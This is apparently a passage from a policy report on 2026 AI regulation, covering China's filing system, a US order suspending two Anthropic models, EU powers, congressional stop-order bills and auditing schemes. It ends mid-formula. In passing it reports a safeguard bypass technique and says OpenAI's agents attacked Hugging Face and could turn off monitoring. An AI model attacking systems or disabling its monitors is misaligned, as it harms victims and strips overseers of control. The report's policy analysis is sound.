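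The company sends its provincial CAC office the results in a self-assessment report, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also creates accounts so officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had passed this testing to outside agencies. Nobody has published what the testers ask, but all the insiders expected them to concentrate on content. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or just forwarded the documents to the central office. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a round of review at each level.

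Once the central office accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list and the company can launch it. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires providers to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page. The rule also covers apps that other firms build on the company's model. Canada's register, by contrast, may give only the vendor's name. If Chinese officials find a fault in a filed model, they should be able to use the registrations to identify the apps that depend on it.

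### More than 1,200 services and no published refusals

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The October figures come from the CAC. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) report its earlier announcements. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the two oldest counts of services. The figure of 105 apps is the 2025 total minus that year's additions. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the figures are not counts of models or companies.

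In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 services, or about 50 a month, while CAISI had been completing about two evaluations a month. The CAC has an easier job, because Chinese companies do much of the testing themselves from a standard list, and judging an answer about history takes far less skill than finding out whether a model can break into a bank. Even so, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models.

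Waiting times seem to have fallen since, at least in the capital. Beijing had about 30 percent of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). City officials now advise applicants one to one and in February put the average time at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), though Beijing competes for AI companies and so has an interest in advertising a short wait.

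Refusals are much harder to count because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. The other 55 percent does not measure the refusal rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to launch them.

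Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system for phones and computers, is the clearest known case of a withheld entry. Apple began submitting parts of it in early 2025. China suspended the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The CAC registered the service in July 2026, and the Chinese version will use models from Alibaba and Baidu (Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026)). Officials can therefore hold up a product for a year, but the suspension doesn't prove that Apple's system had failed a test.

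### What outsiders can learn

The public list identifies each service, the company behind it, its province, the date and the filing number. The government does not publish the self-assessment, the blocked keywords, the test questions or the results. Publishing the keywords would help people evade the filters and show them what the government does not want discussed.

Researchers can therefore follow the industry's growth and see who is in it, but they cannot find out how any model scored. The lists gave Bit Wise its only official hint that the CAC was running two systems, because the CAC announced generative AI services separately from its website for algorithm filings. Almost everything else in the article about how the tests work came from lawyers. Chinese officials check the models but the public has to trust the result, whereas Californians can read a developer's summary of its own risk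 assessments, which no official has to check.

### Control over providers and content

The filing system gives the state firm control over who offers AI to the public, partly because other companies help enforce it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that app stores must verify compliance before they list a service. Huawei has added a check for generative AI filings to its store. Hadfield wanted business customers to do this checking for a register of frontier models. In China, a few app stores do much of it, which makes enforcement simpler to supervise.

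The CAC also searches for offenders. A campaign that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents in its first stage, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's digest *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is several times the number of services and apps then on the official lists. Missing filings were one target, along with weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, so the number of unfiled products is unknown. The CAC was enforcing the rules energetically, but many products had reached the public without following them.

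The system mainly regulates content, and the government's definition of harmful content is partly political. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in China, observes that political requirements increasingly shape how models are designed and operated. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI. The state can use the same procedure to make a company fix a chatbot that leaks personal data and to make it change what the chatbot tells users about the country's history.

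### Severe risks, internal models and open weights

The system does much less about the catastrophic risks that American and European laws address. The 2024 technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But these are not among the 31 risks the question bank has to cover. The 90 percent pass mark would also be the wrong kind of standard for them, because even one correct answer about a pathogen could help someone cause serious harm, while a chatbot that mishandles one political question in ten may embarrass the government.

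CAISI's jailbreaking tests of DeepSeek's models showed that models from a country with strict content rules can still be easy to misuse. However, CAISI tested downloaded copies, and the filters on DeepSeek's own service might have caught more jailbreaking attempts.

Chinese incident reporting also emphasizes content. Guidance issued by TC260 in September 2025 asks providers to report serious failures at once if, for example, five occur within 24 hours or they affect more than 10,000 users. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* gives grave breaches of socialist values and large data leaks as examples of such failures. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would more likely come under China's general rules for cybersecurity incidents, which give most network operators four hours to report a larger incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

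Models used only inside a company do not have to be filed under the generative AI rules. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The duty to file depends on a service's audience, regardless of how much computation is behind it. A small firm must therefore file its homework helper, while a developer need not file a far more capable model that it uses only for its own research. A draft rule on research ethics from August 2025 would have covered some of this exempt work by requiring a second, expert review of projects such as highly autonomous decision systems.

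The Measures also do not appear to require a filing from a developer that only publishes a model's parameters for people abroad. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot needs a filing to run a chatbot on K3 for Chinese users, as does any other company that hosts the model for users in China. But someone in another country can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the CAC has no control over this. The CAC can act against some open publication in China, and its 2026 campaign took down nine open-source datasets.

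So far, the 2026 changes have extended the system to more products but have not directed it at severe risks. In July the CAC announced the first seven services that run on the phone itself, including Apple's. Rules on human-like companions, which took effect the same day, forbid providers from designing for emotional dependence or blurring the line between person and machine. Chambers reports that companion services with a million registered users need a security assessment. At the end of July, China's planning agency said it would speed up work on a national AI law, which could go further.

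### A record or a permit

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the system in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan says regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model, which makes the process more like licensing. Bit Wise's interviews and Apple's long wait support Sheehan's description for public chatbots, while Zhang's fits the algorithm filing better.

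A register works as a permit if a company needs an entry to operate and the authority may withhold one. New York's register of developers meets only the first condition, since officials have no grounds to reject a truthful statement, so it is a record. China's algorithm filing is also closer to a record, because the 2022 rules let a company launch before filing. China's generative AI filing meets both conditions even though Article 17 refers companies to those same rules for the procedure, so a scheme's name and legal wording are not enough to classify it.

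The CAC can withhold an entry because it objects to the model's output, and the company then has to change the model to get it listed. When a registry returns a form for a missing address, as every registry does, the applicant only has to correct the form. Officials can also press a company to change its model without refusing the filing, because the company can't launch until they accept it and loses sales while it waits.

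Calling the procedure a filing also seems to spare officials some of the duties that come with a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide on an application, and requires it to explain a refusal in writing and tell the applicant how to appeal. A company stuck in its fourth round of testing has not been refused, so it has no decision to appeal.

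## Powers to restrict or stop a model

China's regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by leaving it off a list. The US government has no such list, but on 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter, and two of the company's models went out of use the same day as a result. Over the next two months, the government influenced when OpenAI could release a new model and drew up an unpublished framework for later cases. Several bills in Congress would set out in law who may stop a model and how, as an EU law already does.

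### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the letter came, according to Asia Times. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It cited national security authorities and instructed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

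The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the government removed the public's access to the models. That was the order's effect, but its text did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic presumably could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it could obey an order about foreigners only by cutting off Americans too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the same order and keep its American customers. CSIS describes the order as blocking "non-U.S. citizens", which may be slightly too broad, since export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens.

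In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence to export a particular product, without first changing the published rules. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which is how an export order could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's parameters. The Biden administration wrote a rule covering them in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

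Export controls are useful to a government that wants to act quickly, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but it had little chance of getting a judge to rule quickly on whether the evidence justified the order.

That evidence is hard to assess because most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. The company says the letter gave no details and officials described the problem only verbally. It understood that they were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It says other public models, including OpenAI's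 GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

If officials acted only because someone could get past some of the safeguards, they were applying a standard that no developer could meet, judging by UK AISI's tests. The government's best answer would be that a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking. That would be a good reason to restrict Mythos-class models, but officials would have to show that the gap exposed abilities other models lacked. Anthropic denies that it did, though the government may have had classified evidence to the contrary.

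The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so it ended around the start of July.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of "trusted partners" and gave the government their names. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the model was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

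OpenAI's preview lasted 12 days, which is short compared with any of the review periods in the licensing proposals. It closely followed the June executive order's plan for early release to trusted partners, although the government had not yet finished writing the framework, which was due in August.

Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking what it contained. The reasons for keeping test questions and thresholds secret don't justify hiding the procedure, because the government could publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object, all without revealing anything about the tests.

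### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It says the president now determines which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and the think tank sees the export order as an implicit threat to every developer.

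The think tank also worries about how a president could use this power. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Hypothetically, a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which his family had invested, or name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

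The administration bases its position on the June order, which makes the framework voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. The order did not require OpenAI to hold a preview, and no one has identified a rule that OpenAI broke by planning an open launch. But the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later, and an is-informed letter is itself a licensing requirement, although it covers only exports.

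Anthropic did not need a licence when it launched two models on 9 June. From 12 June it needed one to serve foreigners, and in practice it could not serve anyone. OpenAI never legally needed permission, but it waited for the government's approval. For about four weeks, the government therefore decided when two of the leading developers could offer their newest models to the public. These two cases from a single summer do not show that every developer needs government approval.

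The arrangement looks more like a stop order that the government can threaten to use again. It is lighter than licensing for developers that officials ignore, since they can simply launch. It is arguably worse for developers that attract officials' attention, because a licensing agency would normally have to publish its standards, decide by a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

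### What the AI Office can do

The EU has a statutory process, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act sets out the powers roughly in order of severity:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office asks for documents, sometimes after talking to the developer informally.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The office examines the model itself. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt this.
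3. **Required measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. **Restriction or withdrawal (also Article 93).** The Commission can have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
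5. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for these measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks the fine, so it amounts to an order. The Commission can also fine a developer earlier, for example for sending misleading documents. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

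The Commission can act on broader grounds than American officials could under the bills now in Congress. CSIS notes that the EU counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as systemic risks, whereas American legislators mostly set a threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the European process is much slower than the one the US government used in June. The Act sets no timetable for moving from one step to the next, so a developer that cooperates with each request could keep its model on sale for months while the office reviews the documents.

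The office has had these powers for only four months. There seems to be no public record of it restricting a model or fining a developer, although it could have requested documents privately. Europeans did lose access to two frontier models in 2026, but that was because of the letter from Washington.

### The bills in Congress

The proposals differ on who may stop a model, what they must prove and who can overrule them. Any American law would have to settle these questions.

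| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Checks on the decision | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then a federal court | Introduced in July; sponsor revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape | The judge decides before anything stops | Shown to lawmakers in October |
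| Senate draft | The federal government | The model is unsafe | The company can go to federal court | Under negotiation in September, without published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident | Consultation with the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | In a House committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, through a review before release | Serious cyber threats or help with weapons | The developer can release the model if the review is late | Introduced in November |

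The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. An order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

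The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. He would first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he decided that the danger was too close to wait. If he served the order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days to rule on the request, which could take him as late as 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market longer, he would need a final order with written findings, which would last up to 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

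Except on constitutional questions, no judge could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, which could take the full 45 days. The suspension of Fable and Mythos lasted less than half as long, so if the Act had been in force in June, the suspension could have ended before a judge was able to look at the evidence. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the government.

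The developer would still get far more procedural protection than Anthropic did. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information he had relied on and show that it supported the order. He would also have to send the order to Congress within three days, and publish any final order with sensitive details removed.

The grounds for restricting or stopping a model are looser than they sound. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, but it counts such a risk as *imminent* if it is "present or impending". A risk can be present long before any harm is close, so a Secretary could argue that any model with dangerous enough abilities already met the test. An online essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. It is right that the government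 would see a lot, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt nobody. That requirement would have covered many of the escapes that California's law does not cover. The Secretary's reading of "present" would determine whether he could have stopped OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of the events of June. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over anything done outside it. But an administration could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction. The letter to Anthropic cited national security without details, and a future administration could say it was concerned about espionage, or about a danger that fell short of catastrophe,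 and continue to use export law. A request like the one to OpenAI would be even harder to police, because a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade the federal district court in Washington, D.C., before anyone had to stop using a model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. This would protect developers better, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that after June. The process need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in an emergency. But the judge would rule on technical claims at short notice, probably without her own expert. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

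*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between two Republican senators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democratic senator, Amy Klobuchar. Their draft bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, but the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should test the models.

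The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, under rules written by the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The rules would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. That may be too late to be much use, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

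The American AI Security Act is closer to licensing than to a stop order. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before launching. As in OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the government's ability to block a release would also depend on staffing.

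The penalties for disobeying a stop order are much larger than California's fines. For a product earning $20 million a day, as in the licensing example, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day would take half the revenue, and a rich company might decide to pay it and keep selling. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would take all the revenue. The FRONTIER Act adds criminal penalties to its smaller fine, including up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. Executives would probably take these more seriously than either fine.

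### Prospects

None of these proposals is law. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a summary of a new version on 19 November and said the full text would follow (press release, Targeted News Service). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes would widen incident reporting, add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, and let states keep stricter laws. They would not obviously affect the emergency powers. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, another of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

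In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is still four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and well below the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces", so a bill will probably need either the support of a fair number of Republicans or a change of mind from Trump. A change of mind is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, because his administration has already taken two models off the market.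 A law like the FRONTIER Act would give him clearer power to do that, but would also require him to justify using it.

Shutdown powers lost support in the states after California's bill failed, but federal interest in them has recovered quickly. By November, even a business group, the Leadership Now Project, was calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

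### Where a stop order fails

A stop order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers and that the developer wants to sell. Other models are much harder to stop. Fable and Mythos met both conditions, and Anthropic could shut them off in an evening.

**Published parameters.** Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people may have copies by the time the government orders a stop, even if it acts within days. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to altered versions of the model, and normally to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Officials could try to argue that a website that kept offering the files was acting with the developer. They could hardly argue this about a student who had downloaded the model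 before the order and was running it at home. The EU's power to recall a model has the same practical problem, whatever the law allows.

**Stolen parameters.** If someone steals a model's parameters, the developer's customers will obey an order to stop using the model, but the thief will not. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the order could make things worse, because people defending their systems would lose the model while the attacker kept it. Anthropic says the ability that worried the government is one that defenders use every day. Officials would do better to warn likely targets and help them repair their software, perhaps with the same model.

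**Models abroad.** Export controls, which can keep American models from foreigners, don't stop Americans from using foreign models. Anyone with enough hardware could run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer might well cover Moonshot, but a US court would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing. Josh Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open models from the US government's own devices. That ban would be easier to enforce, but everyone else could still use the models. An order restricting foreigners' access also cuts off allies. On its face, the June directive covered most of the British testers at UK AISI, who had just been testing Fable's safeguards for faults.

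**Internal use.** The June order required Anthropic to lock out its foreign staff, but it did not bar American employees from using the models. The EU's powers mostly cover models on the European market, so the Commission probably could not stop a developer from using one in its own laboratory in California. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the Act probably would not have covered that attack.

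The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the Secretary would first have to learn that a dangerous model existed. He would depend on the developer's quarterly summaries, its incident reports and, for the largest developers, independent assessors they would have to hire. The assessors would have to tell him of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. All these sources would rely heavily on records the developer keeps. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, so for the first few days nobody at the company could have told the Secretary what to stop.

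A developer may also be unable to comply with an order to stop a model. If its agents can turn off monitoring, as OpenAI's could, the developer cannot be sure it has shut down every copy. The Kill Switch Act is the only one of these bills designed mainly to address that problem, and it would be more useful if it also covered models that companies have not released.

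## Outside auditors and industry self-regulation

A government that is short of testers can have private experts do the checking. The government sets the goal, such as requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the experts check whether they do. Private firms can pay the salaries such experts command, while CAISI and UK AISI can't. But the experts are usually paid by the companies they check.

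In the simplest form of outside auditing, a developer hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. For stricter oversight, the government can decide who may work as an auditor or assign one to each developer. It can also let the industry run a regulatory body that writes rules and punishes members under an agency's supervision. Illinois has passed a law providing for auditors hired by the developer, California is drawing up lists of approved auditors, and the White House may let developers set up their own regulatory body.

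### Illinois: an auditor the developer hires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the Californian and New York acts by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out. In 2027, large developers must file an ownership statement much like New York's. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The Act sets no date for finishing an audit, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

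The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The audit would still settle some disputes. For example, The Midas Project could only infer from published reports that OpenAI had not assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, but an auditor could ask to see any assessment.

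The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. But the developer picks the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The act does not expressly mention access to the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to run tests might first have to argue that "materials" includes the models.

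Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. If they ask for more, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may know things that the state does not. A bad report triggers no automatic penalty. The attorney general can use it as a reason to sue for fines as large as New York's, but nobody can use it to hold back a model.

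### California: lists of approved auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. It became law as Chapter 178, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version, which set a 12-month limit for auditors who had recently worked for the company under audit.

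SB 813 adds a more select group of auditors, called *independent verification organizations* (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what auditors have to show to join and the grounds for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider auditors' expertise and financial ties, and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help choose its own auditors.

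Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. The main legal benefit of doing so would come in court. If someone sues a developer over harm that its model caused, the fact that the developer was audited under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. The clause mentions only the fact of the audit, but a sensible judge would want to know what the auditor found before giving the developer any credit.

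The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a more ambitious version of the bill from July, in which a seven-member commission would have published one standard for complying with the law and a higher one for systems that went well beyond it. The final law has no commission, and each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Two approved auditors could therefore examine the same model in different ways and reach results that are not comparable.

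Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. California has a process for approving auditors, though it leaves audits voluntary. Since the main developers do business in both states, they could fill much of the gap by hiring California-approved auditors for their Illinois audits, but neither state requires this.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen promises over rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

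1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from breaking into other people's systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

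Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, but a bank that neglects it must answer to a regulator. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Duball describes the United States as continuing to rely on self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its leaders, Emil Michael, will build a system for developers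 to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They did not specify a penalty, but the June export order had already given developers a warning. The leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on a set of dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist. The announced dates do not include one for an auditor's first report, which, under the reported terms, is to go to the board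 committee rather than to the government or the public.

The chemical industry has tried something similar. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, that members improved more slowly than non-members. At that time the code had neither outside audits nor real penalties. The accord improves on this by including outside audits, but it also lacks penalties.

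### Regulatory markets

Hadfield wants to give private auditors more power, under stronger government control. She developed this idea, which she calls *regulatory markets*, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. She thinks current policy lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, when governments should decide that, but that governments don't know enough to write the technical rules.

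She would divide the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and safeguards needed to reach that outcome. Each developer must sign up with one of them and meet its requirements. A developer in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government. If a regulator's methods don't achieve the outcome, the government can suspend or cancel its licence.

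Competition among private regulators is supposed to attract investment. A regulator that found a cheaper or more accurate way to test for dangerous abilities would win customers, so investors would have a reason to fund the research. Public testing bodies depend on the legislature for funding.

An obvious objection to private regulators is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Hadfield accepts that regulators would want to please their customers, but says the risk of losing their licence, and with it all their customers, would limit how lenient they could be. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one that misled the government. She claims only that private regulators are probably no easier for industry to capture than public ones, and may be harder.

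Evidence from other markets is less reassuring. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass cars, and more likely to lose the customers they failed. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found a similar pattern among credit rating agencies. When a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two largest, the larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

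Hadfield's answer depends on the government noticing. Leniency pays a private regulator if

*g* > *d* × *V*

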